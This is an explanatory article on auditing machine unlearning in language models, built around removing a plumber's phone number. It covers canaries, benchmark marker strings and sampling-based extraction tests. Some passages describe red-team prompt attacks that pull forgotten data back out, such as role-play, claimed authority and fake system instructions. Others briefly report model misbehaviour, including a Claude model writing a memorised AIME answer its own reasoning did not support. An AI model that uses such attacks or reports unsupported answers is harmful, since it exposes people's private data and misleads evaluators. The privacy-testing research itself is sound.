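The model memorized late canaries best when the learning rate was constant, but those canaries scored close to chance when the rate shrank during training. A developer who added all its canaries near the end could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the risk to the rest of the training data. It is safer to spread canaries through the training run and record where each one appeared.

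Canaries affect each other, which complicates using them to track an update. In GPT-OSS-20B, one set of canaries that appeared four times each had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary in the run appeared four times, and 13.29 when the run also included canaries repeated a different number of times. In the screenshot task, adding frequently repeated canaries raised the median exposure of codes that appeared only once from 4.11 to 6.99.

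This resembles the finding by Borkar and colleagues that adding some people's email addresses made others easier to extract. A large set of canaries gives better statistics but can raise the scores it is supposed to measure. It is unclear whether the result exaggerates the danger to the plumber. Her listing has no canaries beside it, but the training data may include thousands of other listings that have a similar effect. The developer should not add new canaries between versions and then compare the scores of the old ones, because a rise might come from the new canaries rather than from weakened unlearning.

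### From canaries to real records

A random code after a made-up name is easy to score, but much sensitive text looks nothing like it, so a test built only on such codes would miss some kinds of secret. Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, wrote 50 realistic sentences that hinted at secrets such as illegal price-fixing or a hidden pregnancy. A tool for removing names, dates and numbers hid the sensitive ending of only two of them. In pilot tests, the models memorized none of the sentences that appeared eight times or fewer, but those models had at most 82 million weights, so that threshold is out of date.

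Canaries can also be made from real text. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes using examples that the researchers had held back from training, including emails from Enron. Other canaries kept the first 30 tokens of a real example and continued with machine-written text, which the researchers selected to be neither too predictable nor too strange. They used only examples whose openings differed clearly from all the others. This makes the scores easier to interpret but leaves out records with near-duplicates, which are among the hardest to remove.

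Canaries can show that an unlearning method is inadequate, but they can't show that it removed a particular real record, because even a realistic canary's score applies only to that canary. Suppose 20 of the 100 forgotten codes still rank near the top. The developer then has good reason to doubt that the update removed the plumber's number, because the same procedure failed on records whose every copy was in the forget set. If none of the codes rank near the top, that is weaker evidence that her number was removed, because it may also appear in an old advertisement that nobody added to the forget set, and the canaries had no such unlisted copies.

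Another limit is that canaries must be planted before training. *TAPE* (2025), a paper on auditing unlearning, makes the same objection to planted triggers and proposes comparing the model before and after the unlearning update instead. If a released model has no canaries, its developer could fine-tune a copy on some and then unlearn them, but this would test the removal of newly learned text, and text from the original training may behave differently. The developer has to rely on tests of real content for that model, but can plant canaries in its successor.

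### Marker strings and what it means when a model recites one

Marker strings deal with a different problem, the return of unwanted documents through new training data. They are most common in benchmarks, sets of test questions used to compare models. If the questions and answers enter the training data, a model can score well by memorizing them. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how every task in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, carries the same long identifier. Developers can search their training data for the identifier and drop every document that contains it. Researchers can also prompt a finished model for the identifier to check whether marked text was in its training data.

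*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations from November, continues the practice by including a marker in every item. Its creators can also generate new test questions if the old ones leak. Anyone who publishes sensitive material for research could mark it in the same way, but the plumber can't mark her listing because she doesn't control the directory.

The BIG-bench marker is too long for a model to guess, so a model that recites it with web search switched off has almost certainly seen it in training. The model may still not have trained on the tests, because blog posts and online discussions quote the marker too. Even if the training data included the tests, the marker appeared in every file, while each question may have appeared only once. Repetition makes memorization more likely, so a model could easily learn the marker and hardly any of the questions.

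The evidence that GPT-4 was trained on parts of BIG-bench is stronger than a recited canary string. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledged that parts of the benchmark had accidentally entered the training set, and left it out of the reported results. A blog post, *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), relays a test of 19 tasks on the version of GPT-4 without assistant training. That model recited the canary string and also reproduced large portions of code from four of the tasks. The code is direct evidence that the model had memorized some of the marked material, which the string alone could not provide.

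More recent models have recited the marker too. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro recites it reliably, and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. A follow-up post, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and several older models recite it as well. It also says that Google chooses to filter by searching for the text of benchmark questions instead of the marker. The post argues that this will miss benchmarks that nobody listed, along with discussions of their answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that matching the questions is the stronger method because it also catches copies without a marker. The two methods catch different documents, and the commenter would have preferred to use both. If Google does filter this way, Gemini's recitation is weak evidence that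 it trained on the benchmark questions.

Results from short markers are easier to misinterpret. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, has a 28-character marker made up of the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six arbitrary-looking characters. It checks for an exact match, then for a close one in case a model gets a character wrong. The similarity score is 1 minus the share of characters that would have to change. A model that had learned only the usual format of such markers could guess the first 22 characters and score at least about 0.79. The threshold for a close match has to be higher than that, or such a guess will be counted as memorization.

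An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes treated details from a fictional experiment as real, according to the Claude 4 system card (May 2025), the report Anthropic published with its models. It referred to Jones Foods, an invented chicken company that was supposedly involved in its training. Anthropic attributed this to about 150,000 public transcripts from one of its own research papers. The transcripts had no marker, and they had entered the training data without the instructions that explained the fiction.

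Anthropic trained the model further on the paper's prompts, with answers based on the behavior of an earlier Claude model. It did not describe retraining the model without the transcripts. The further training removed most, but not all, of the unwanted behavior, and Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to that paper for this model. It began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes, which can help with future training sets but not with copies others had already made.

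Filtering by marker also lets unmarked copies through. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic reported dropping documents that contained either of two well-known markers or closely matched benchmark text. Yet the model's answer to one question from AIME, a school mathematics competition, was suspicious. Its working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it wrote the correct answer, 237. Anthropic found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models still in the training data. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic warned that the same problem might have inflated that model's AIME score of 99.79%. Anthropic has asked people to mark both benchmark questions and models' answers to them, but anyone who rewrites a question can leave the marker out.

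## How is a repeated extraction test designed and read?

Canaries measure how well an unlearning method works in general. To find out whether a model will still print the plumber's own number, the developer needs an extraction test. The developer should fix the test's questions, settings and scoring in advance so that results from different versions can be compared.

### Choosing the questions

The test starts with a list of the removed items. The plumber's entry would include her number in every common format, and her name both as she spells it and as the old advertisement misspelled it. The list also needs other people from the directory, since removing one person's data can expose someone else's. It should also include harmless questions, such as how to fix a dripping tap, because otherwise a model that can no longer answer anything would pass.

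Each item needs several phrasings. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would get 25% right. The model scored 66.5% before unlearning. After unlearning with a method called ELM, it got about 30% right on the original questions, but 57.3% when irrelevant text in another language came first. None of the other methods showed a comparable rise, and most rephrasings had little effect, so a developer can't easily predict which wording will raise the score.

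Adding more phrasings doesn't always reveal more leakage. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) scores each fact by the worst result across its phrasings, and reports that adding fill-in-the-blank questions and hints did not increase leakage by this measure.

### Fixing the sampling settings

A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, and two settings control the randomness. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. Top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, so at a top-p of 0.2 the model often has only one token to choose from.

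*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) varied temperature and top-p on models that had unlearned some of TOFU's invented authors. With top-p at 0.2, leakage barely rose with repeated sampling, even at a high temperature, but with top-p at 1 it rose even at a low temperature. A developer who tests at low settings could therefore miss leaks that customers will see at higher ones. The test should use both the product's default settings and the highest settings that customers can choose.

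Many published tests always take the most likely token instead of sampling at random. This makes a test easy to repeat, but it can miss memorized text, as with the planted nine-digit number. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one wrong token spoiled the rest of a 50-token passage with this method, while random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

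### How many samples are enough?

Suppose each answer has a probability p of containing the plumber's number. The probability that one answer does not contain it is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent answers all fail to contain it is (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

chance of seeing at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, then 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of finding the leak. Hayes and colleagues also turn the formula round to give the number of samples needed for a chosen chance of success, c:

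n ≥ log(1 − c) ÷ log(1 − p)

| Leak rate per answer | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing a leak | Expected leaks in a million such queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

The same arithmetic limits what a test that finds no leaks can prove. If the true leak rate were 0.1%, a test of 3,000 samples would still find no leaks about 5% of the time. A developer who gets this result can't confidently rule out a rate just under 0.1%, or about 1,000 leaks in a million such queries. As a rule of thumb, if n samples contain no leaks, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n. To support a claim of less than one leak in a million queries, the developer would need about three million samples with no leaks.

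Spreading the samples over many phrasings is usually better than using them all on one. Suppose the model leaks 3% of the time in response to one phrasing and never in response to 29 others. A test that uses each phrasing 100 times has a 95% chance of finding the leak, while one that uses a single non-leaking phrasing 3,000 times has no chance.

An average leak rate can also hide differences between items. LUNAR is an unlearning method that redirects a model's internal signals so that it answers questions about the removed content with something like "I don't know". In a 2026 test on invented legal contracts, a model treated with LUNAR gave the removed answer to about 5% of questions on one try and to about 30% within sixteen tries. If every question had leaked at 5% per try, about 56% would have leaked within sixteen tries, so some questions must have leaked much more readily than others.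 Similarly, an average of 0.1% across 1,000 people could mean that the model prints one person's number every time and no one else's, so the developer should report each person's result separately.

It is also wasteful to estimate the chance of a leak within sixteen tries by drawing only sixteen samples, which gives a yes or a no. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 samples per question and work out how often a random group of k of them would include a leak. If c of the n samples leaked, the estimate is:

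1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With two leaks in 200 samples, the estimated chance of a leak within sixteen tries is about 15%.

A developer who has the weights can often calculate p without sampling. The model processes the prompt and the target text in one pass, and multiplying the probabilities of the target's tokens gives p, however small. Hayes and colleagues compared this method with drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed. They then used it on 10,000 emails in the training data of a 2.8-billion-weight model. Always choosing the most likely token extracted 1.3% of the emails' test passages, while enough random samples could have extracted up to 9.04%.

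The shortcut covers only one exact string after one exact prompt. It would miss the plumber's number if the model wrote it with a hyphen or put a polite sentence before it. It also tests the model without the filter or the search tool, so the developer still has to sample answers from the complete product.

### Fixed questions and adaptive searches

Repeating the same question eventually yields few new answers. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that had unlearned 20 of TOFU's fictional authors with SimNPO. Using one fixed prompt per question, they extracted 18.5% of the forgotten answers within ten samples, 34.5% within 100 and 45.25% within 1,000. They recovered 60% when they used a second model to rewrite the prompts, keeping those that came closest to a leak and revising them again.

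The comparison favors the search because it could try up to 4,220 prompts per question. But the extra tries probably don't explain all of the difference. With another unlearning method, 1,000 samples recovered 1.75% of the answers, while the search recovered 16.5%.

A more serious problem is that the model writing the prompts had access to the hidden answers. It was instructed not to include them, but in one of the paper's examples, the rewritten prompt named the city the unlearned model was supposed to have forgotten. A tester needs to discard such prompts, because the unlearned model can copy the answer from them.

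An adaptive search also produces different prompts each time, so it is a poor way to compare two versions. A developer could run a search occasionally, add the prompts that worked to the fixed test, and rerun them on every later version as regression tests.

### Deciding what counts as a leak

For a phone number, the scoring rule can be simple. A program removes the spaces and punctuation from the answer and looks for the plumber's seven digits. It can record near misses separately, since six correct digits suggest that the model has stored some information about the number.

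Other kinds of data need different scoring rules. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scored postcodes by the share of characters in the right position, birth years by how many years the answer was off, and blood types as right or wrong.

Sentences are harder to score. Many tests count how many words an answer shares with the correct one, but Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that the sensitive part may be only a word or two. If the correct answer is "The author's father was a florist", the answer "The author's father was a baker" shares most of its words but doesn't reveal his occupation. The researchers preferred to use a model to check whether the answer implies the hidden fact.

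The rule must also cover invalid answers. In the study by Jang and colleagues, a model treated with a method called RMU gave a valid choice only 40% of the time. Those choices were right about 40% of the time, but the researchers gave every invalid answer the 25% expected from guessing, so the overall score was only about 30%. This made the model seem to know almost nothing, although its valid answers were noticeably better than chance.

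### What would a model that never saw the data say?

One question used by Reisizadeh and colleagues asks which bus number will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. A reference model trained without the news article gave this answer in at least one of 64 samples, presumably because 669 is a natural guess for a new route number. Testers who looked only at the unlearned models would have counted the same answer as a leak.

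Guessing had a large effect on their results for TOFU. The reference model, which had nothing to forget, had a leakage score of 0.169 with one sample per question and 0.622 with 128, on a scale from 0 to 1. One unlearned model scored 0.552 with 128 samples, which would look like a serious failure without the reference model's higher score for comparison. Another scored 0.835, which is much stronger evidence that it had kept some of the data.

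With enough samples, a model can produce a real phone number by chance. If every number in the plumber's town begins with the same three digits and the model always produces them, it has only four digits left to guess. Each guess then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and 3,000 guesses have a 26% chance of including her number at least once. Long passages are much less likely to be produced by chance. Hayes and colleagues found that 4.4% of passages from the training data had at least a 90% chance of being extracted in 500,000 samples, compared with only 0.3% of comparable passages the model had never seen.

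Few developers can afford to retrain a large model just for this comparison. A cheaper check is to choose 100 decoy numbers that share the first three digits of the plumber's number but don't appear in the training data, and count how often each one appears in the same answers. If the plumber's number appears far more often than any decoy, the model is unlikely to have guessed it.

As with canaries, a score far below the reference model's can also be a warning. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) argues that testers should compare the full range of answers from the two models, not just check whether the unlearned model avoids the listed ones.

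### A test of four unlearning methods

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, illustrates how much these choices matter. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, on all of TOFU's authors, then used four methods to make copies of the model unlearn two of those authors. On a standard measure of how closely an unlearned model resembles a reference model, three methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999 out of 1, and the fourth scored 0.765.

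The researchers next asked each model 40 questions about the two authors, using eight prompt families: role-play, claimed authority, imitation system instructions, direct questions, hypothetical questions, multiple choice, step-by-step reasoning and text completion. One model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the hidden answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

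Average recovery ranged from 72.8% to 84.3%, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. Multiple-choice prompts recovered the least, at 45% to 70%. Direct questions, which ask for the fact with little disguise, recovered 77.5% to 82.5%. The paper gives no recovery rate for the original English questions under the same judge, so it is hard to tell how much the special prompts added.

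The 0.2 threshold is low, and the judge's scores do not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. One of the researchers read ten responses without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one of the other three, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the hidden answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this wrong answer 0.739. Another response stated the hidden fact clearly but scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

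A different threshold would not have solved the problem, because the wrong answer about the parents scored higher than five of the six answers that did reveal something. Ten responses are also too few to measure the judge's accuracy. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, seven agreements would be consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. They instead chose the ten to cover all the methods and prompt families, and they present the audit only as a rough check.

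As further support for the judge, Gupta and colleagues report that its scores correlated strongly (0.924) with a measure of word overlap across all 1,280 responses. But word overlap has the same weakness as the judge. Both could easily overrate the sentence about the architect and the journalist, because it has almost the same structure as the correct one.

The study's largest gap is that the researchers did not test a reference model on the eight prompt families. They used one only for the standard measure. Some of the recovered facts look easy to guess, such as that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City and is male. Because the researchers revised and retried failed prompts, a model without this information would have had several chances to guess. A reference model score of 70% on the same test would mean the unlearning had nearly succeeded, while a score of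 10% would mean it had failed almost completely.

But guessing can't explain how one unlearned model reproduced a 27-word sentence from the forget set verbatim. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. Long verbatim answers like this one show that the gap exists, but the 72.8% to 84.3% figures don't measure its size.

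The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them plainly. Only 33 of 1,116 answers, or 2.95%, counted as leaks. This low rate doesn't show that other languages are safe, because the researchers scored these answers by word overlap and not with the judge. The paper doesn't mention translating the correct answers. If they stayed in English, a correct reply in Hindi would share almost no words with the answer it was compared to. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. A multilingual test should score each answer in its own language, or look for something that is the same in every language, such as a phone number.

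### Looking behind the answers

Some content that never appears in a model's answers can still be detected in its probabilities. Hu, Tian and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a birth year, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion weights until the models had memorized all these details, then used five methods to make them unlearn some of the details. After one of these methods, the 7-billion-weight model answered questions about the postcodes it was meant to forget with nonsense and got a perfect score for forgetting.

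The researchers then ignored the model's normal answers and recovered up to 97% of the supposedly forgotten information by looking only at the probabilities of characters that could appear in a postcode. This works because unlearning can make the correct value suspiciously unlikely, as described earlier with canaries. A different unlearning method had trained the model to decline such questions. When the researchers limited that model's output to possible years, the error in its birth years fell from 0.82 to 0.03. Quantizing the models without changing how the researchers read the output recovered little.

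The postcode result covers only five people, and the score counts matching characters, not whole postcodes. These models had also memorized the data perfectly, which is unusual for a fact that appears once or twice on the web. But unlike the test of the eight prompt families, the study included a control. A model trained without the forgotten records went through the same procedure, and its scores stayed near chance. The recovered postcodes therefore came from traces of the training data, not from the procedure.

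People using an ordinary chatbot can't inspect its probabilities this way, but anyone who downloads published weights can. For a developer that keeps its weights private, this check is mainly an early warning. It can show that the plumber's number is still in the weights before a later update makes the model start printing it.

### Acting on the result

Before running the test, the developer should decide what result will trigger action, so that an unwelcome result doesn't influence the decision. Hayes and colleagues recommend no general threshold, because the acceptable risk depends on the content. A company may not care if the model repeats a stock phrase, but one leaked phone number can matter. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could make and ensuring that extraction would take more than that, perhaps by limiting how many queries each user can send.

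For the plumber, a reasonable rule might be to run the test again immediately, with fresh samples, after any exact match. If her number appears again, and more often than the decoys, the developer repairs the model or delays its release. For something as easy to guess as a blood type, one correct answer is very weak evidence, so the rule has to compare rates across many people.

The final run has to use the version of the model that people will get, with the same numerical precision, hidden instructions and default settings. The developer should run the test first with the output filter on, to see what users would see, and then with it off, to see what the filter is hiding.

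If the number appears only with the filter off, the filter protects the plumber, but only where it runs. If the number also appears with the filter on, people can get it from the product, and repairing the filter is probably the fastest fix.

The developer can also use the leaks from the unfiltered run to test the filter. If that run produces 40 answers containing her number, the developer can pass them through the filter and count how many it stops. Even if it stops all 40, it could still miss up to about 7% of such answers.

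## When is such a test wrong, and can testing itself expose the content?

The plumber's test could report a leak when the model has not kept her number, or miss one when it has. Lucky guesses cause some false alarms and small samples cause some misses, but the method of extracting content can also cause both errors. Testing can do harm even when the result is correct, because the update, the old version of the model and the tester's records can all reveal what the developer deleted.

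### Tests that teach the answer

Some testers fine-tune an unlearned model on related text, or use an automated search to find a string of words that, placed before each question, makes the model answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that both methods can give the model the knowledge they seem to uncover.

To test fine-tuning, they used Phi-1.5, a small model released before researchers invented TOFU's 200 authors. They fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors, then tested it on questions they had held back. Its accuracy rose significantly, although the training questions should not have revealed those answers. TOFU's invented lives evidently follow patterns that help a model guess. This casts doubt on tests in which a model fine-tuned on TOFU's remaining authors appears to know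 more about the forgotten ones. Guessing from these patterns doesn't explain every such result, because Khan and Sohel brought back forgotten answers by fine-tuning on everyday instructions.

The automated search has a different problem. In earlier work, researchers had found a 100-token string that helped an unlearned model answer nearly 55% of about 1,300 questions on hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information the string could carry, given a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and how much it would take to specify that many answers out of four options each:

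capacity of the string ≈ 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

information in the answers ≈ 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string therefore had room for all the answers the model got right, but it did not necessarily contain them, since the search had used fewer than ten of the questions. To show that a string can carry answers, the researchers trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then used that copy to find a string. The string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had unlearned nothing, so the gain could not have come from recovering removed content. But a tester would not normally search with a model trained on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tests go wrong this way.

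The risk is greater for a phone number, because seven digits take only about 23 bits, which two tokens could carry. If a search adjusts its prompts until the model prints the plumber's number, the prompts may have supplied the number.

The answer format also affects the result. With the searched string in place, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues used the letter (A to D) with the highest probability as its answer, and 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. Another of their tests measured how short a prompt could draw out the right answer. On this test, one unlearning method seemed slightly effective when the model chose a letter, but it seemed to have made the right answer easier to draw out when the model wrote its answer.

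The paper proposes that a test should add as little information as possible and reflect the ways people will use the model. It recommends that testers state how much information their method could add and report results for several answer formats. It also recommends tests for memorization, because a positive result on one is strong evidence that the content is still there. Asking for the plumber's number in the ways a customer might, without fine-tuning or prompts found by search, follows both principles fairly well.

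### Genuine and apparent recovery

A higher score doesn't always mean that a model has regained usable knowledge. A 2026 test used six versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each made to unlearn hazardous biology by a different method. Cancelling one pattern in the models' internal signals raised the biology score of the RMU version from 28.0% to 53.9% and of a related version from 34.3% to 57.9%. The tester then read what the models wrote for a sample of the questions whose answers had changed. Only 40% of the RMU version's texts and 47% of the related version's gave reasoning that supported the right answer. The rest contradicted it, made no sense, or didn't support it.

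Those figures understate how much of the recovery was genuine. Even for questions that the same two models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the texts supported the answer, so much of the confused writing came from damage that the unlearning had already done. The samples were small, but they suggest that the recovery was real and that the multiple-choice scores overstated it.

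General damage to a model can also produce a false alarm. When the tester fine-tuned the six models on school mathematics problems, one model's biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Guessing would score 25% on either test, so the model had probably been too damaged to answer anything, and the fine-tuning repaired it. The RMU version's result is much harder to explain this way, because its biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5% while its general score fell slightly.

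A test can also miss content because the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes further training of 11 unlearned models to recover forgotten content. The RMU model and a variant of it, whose general behavior had changed little, regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Models with severe general damage regained little, which could look like successful removal. The tester should therefore repeat the extraction test's harmless questions before and after any recovery attempt, and treat the result as inconclusive if the model can't answer them.

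### Clean answers with traces inside

A model can stop giving the forgotten answers while traces of the data remain in its representations, the long lists of numbers it computes when it reads a text. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) presents an audit that measures this. The audit trains a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a text belonged to the forget set. The classifier could often do so after unlearning, even when the model's answers looked clean.

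They then compared the model before and after the update. The information the old model held about which texts were in the forget set has two parts:

information in the old model = information removed + information that remains

To estimate what remains, the researchers trained one classifier on each version and required the two to agree. Anything the classifiers could predict while agreeing had to be available in both versions. The estimate is in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

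An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned some of TOFU's authors retained 0.41 bits after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU. The figure was 0.002 for a model retrained without those authors, so the classifiers were not simply detecting that the forgotten texts looked different from the others.

The audit and a standard forgetting score can rank unlearning methods differently. On Google's Gemma model, NPO got a better standard score than RMU (0.73 against 0.56) but left about three times as much information (0.23 bits against 0.07). The amount of information left also predicted how easily fine-tuning could reverse the unlearning, with a correlation of 0.60 for Llama models, compared with 0.41 for a common test of whether a text was in the training data.

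The method gives a lower bound on what remains, so a high figure is a good reason to reject an update, but a low figure does not prove that the content is gone. Goel and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a figure close to zero could certify removal. RMU left the least information in all three model families they tested, yet the RMU models in the biology tests regained much of what they had lost. Those tests used different data, so the comparison is indirect, but it makes such a certificate doubtful.

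The audit also measures whether the model recognizes the forgotten texts, not whether it can print the plumber's number. It requires access to the internal signals of both the old and new models, and labelled examples of forgotten and other texts. A developer or a regulator with that access could run it, but someone using a chatbot could not.

### Traces left by the update

Unlearning can leave a trace that identifies what the developer removed. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) made 258 unlearned models and identified the removed item with up to 99% accuracy. Their test, called FUMA, uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that has unlearned some content, usually one question and its answer. The tester gets a list of questions without the answers and tries to pick out the one the model unlearned.

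The researchers calculated how much each question would change the weights if training resumed. Unlearning had repeatedly adjusted the weights for one question, which left the model unusually sensitive to it. Using this measure, they identified the unlearned question 99% of the time from a list of five and 98% from a list of 1,000.

The test conditions favored the attack because the models had trained for 600 rounds to forget a single item, mostly with one method, and the changes sat in an adapter that the tester could examine separately from the rest of the model. A simpler measurement that ignored this separation was right about 40% of the time with five questions, compared with 20% for guessing. Testers who had only the models' outputs did little better than guessing, at 20% to 23%. It may be easier to tell that a model has unlearned something than what it unlearned. Chen, Pal and colleagues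 (2026) report in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's behavior and internal signals.

FUMA could reveal that the developer had removed something about the plumber, but it wouldn't reveal her number. That is probably harmless for a plumber, but not for someone who asked a company to remove a medical diagnosis. The researchers also found that longer unlearning and larger forget sets made the trace clearer, so trying to remove content more thoroughly can make the removal easier to detect.

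### Comparing two versions

Exact unlearning avoids a targeted update, but the difference between the old and new models can still reveal the deleted data. Suppose the old model gives a 40% chance that the next digit of the plumber's number is 4 and a 30% chance that it is 7. After retraining without the deleted page, the chance of 4 is still 40%, but the chance of 7 has fallen to 10%. Someone with only the old model would guess 4, but the drop for 7 suggests that the deleted page contained a 7.

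Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this idea by fine-tuning models on a dataset, then retraining from the same base model without a tenth of the data. They gave the models the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word. On one benchmark, Phi-1.5 did this for 10.1% of the passages before retraining and 0.4% after. Using both versions together recovered 22.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the gain was smaller, from 38.4% to 43.8%.

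Anyone who kept the old model could already extract some of the text, but the deletion helped them extract more. It helped less when the old model had memorized the data more strongly, presumably because they could already extract more from that model alone.

The attacker needs the old model's weights, or a saved record of the probabilities it gave, and must know how the deleted text begins. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, the published version of the paper, limits its claim to cases where people can obtain probabilities from both versions, as they can when a developer publishes the weights. The experiment's two versions differed only in the deleted data, but commercial versions usually differ in many other ways, which would probably obscure the effect of the deletion. A developer that has published the old weights can't take them back, but one that keeps its weights private can reduce the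 risk by not giving customers detailed probabilities and by combining removals with other updates.

### What an auditor can learn about other people

An independent audit would protect the plumber if a company falsely claimed to have removed her number. However, *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) proves that, for simple models, such an audit can expose people whose data the company kept.

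In their set-up, the company may carry out only part of the unlearning. The auditor follows the rules but is curious about whether a particular person's record is still in the training data. The auditor knows which records the company should have removed, sends queries to the model and receives slightly noisy probabilities. The theorem uses three quantities:

- α is the chance that the audit passes an incomplete removal.
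- α′ is the chance that it fails a complete one.
- β is the auditor's advantage over guessing whether the other person's record is in the data.

With enough training data, and leaving aside small error terms, the theorem states that:

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

The number κ is larger when the other person's record affects the model much as the deleted records do. A query can detect an incomplete removal only if its answer depends on the deleted records. If a retained record affects the model similarly, the answer also depends on that record, so an accurate audit has to reveal something about it.

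For requests that cover up to a tenth of the data, the researchers estimate that κ is at least about 0.2 for the most exposed person. If both of the audit's error rates are 5%, β is at least 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The auditor could then judge correctly about 59% of the time whether that person's record is in the data, compared with 50% by guessing. An electrician listed in the same directory as the plumber might be this exposed. For most records in the experiments, though, κ was close to zero.

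The proof assumes that training has a single best solution, which is not true for language models. It also assumes that the auditor chooses queries without regard to the person they are curious about. The auditor could in theory choose queries that reveal nothing about the electrician, but would first need to know that the electrician's record was there. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks trained on shopping records and pictures, but did not prove it for them. They did not test language models, or an audit that only checks whether a phone number appears in a written answer.

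Adding more noise to the answers does not solve the problem, because it weakens the audit as much as it protects the electrician, and the auditor can offset the noise by sending more queries.

### Keeping a record of what was deleted

A developer that deletes every trace of the plumber's number can't check whether the number has come back. To keep testing, the developer needs her name for the questions and some way to recognise the number in the answers. The test file becomes a list of everyone who asked for removal, and the results of a failed test contain the leaked content itself. Both need strict access limits, and neither should end up in later training data. A tester who uses another company's model to score the answers also sends that company any leaked content in them.

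The most revealing record is the old model, which the information audit requires. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) also uses it to show that a deletion took place. The evidence is a large fall in the probability of the deleted text between versions, with little change for other text. The paper tests 11 unlearning methods on whether they produce this evidence, forget thoroughly, preserve the model's abilities and hide the deletion from people trying to detect it. No method met all four requirements. The paper's own solution improved most scores, but it uses the original model to draft every answer and rejects drafts that are much less likely under the unlearned model. The plumber's number would therefore be suppressed rather than removed, because it would stay in a model that the company runs every day. A developer that needs the old model for an audit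 should keep it offline and delete it afterwards.

The developer could store the phone number itself as a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the number and can't directly reverse. The test would hash every seven-digit number in the model's answers and look for a match. An ordinary hash gives little protection, because there are only ten million seven-digit numbers and a computer can try them all in seconds. A hash that also depends on a secret key, stored elsewhere, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The developer should choose the decoy numbers before deleting the real one and hash them as well, since a readable list of decoys would reveal the real number's first three digits.

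Hashes work less well for other content. Changing one character of the text changes the whole hash, so the test can't recognise near misses or paraphrases. It also can't calculate the probability that the model assigns to the deleted text, because that requires the text itself. For a copyrighted passage, the developer could hash short overlapping runs of words and count the matches, but the test would still miss a secret described in new words.

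Testers can use synthetic stand-ins, such as canaries (made-up strings planted in the training data), without keeping anyone's real data. But these can't show whether real data that was removed, such as a plumber's phone number, has returned. They also have to be random, or a model could guess some of them from patterns like those in TOFU, a dataset of fictional author profiles.

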